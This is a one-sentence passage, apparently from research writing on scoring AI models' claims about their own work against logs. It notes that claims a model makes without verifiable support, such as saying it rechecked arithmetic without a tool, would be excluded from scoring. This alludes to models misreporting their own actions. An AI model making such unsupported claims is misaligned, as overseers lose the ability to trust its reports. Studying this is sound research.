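Researchers would also have to exclude from both the penalty and the count any claims they can't verify from the log, such as having rechecked the arithmetic without a tool.
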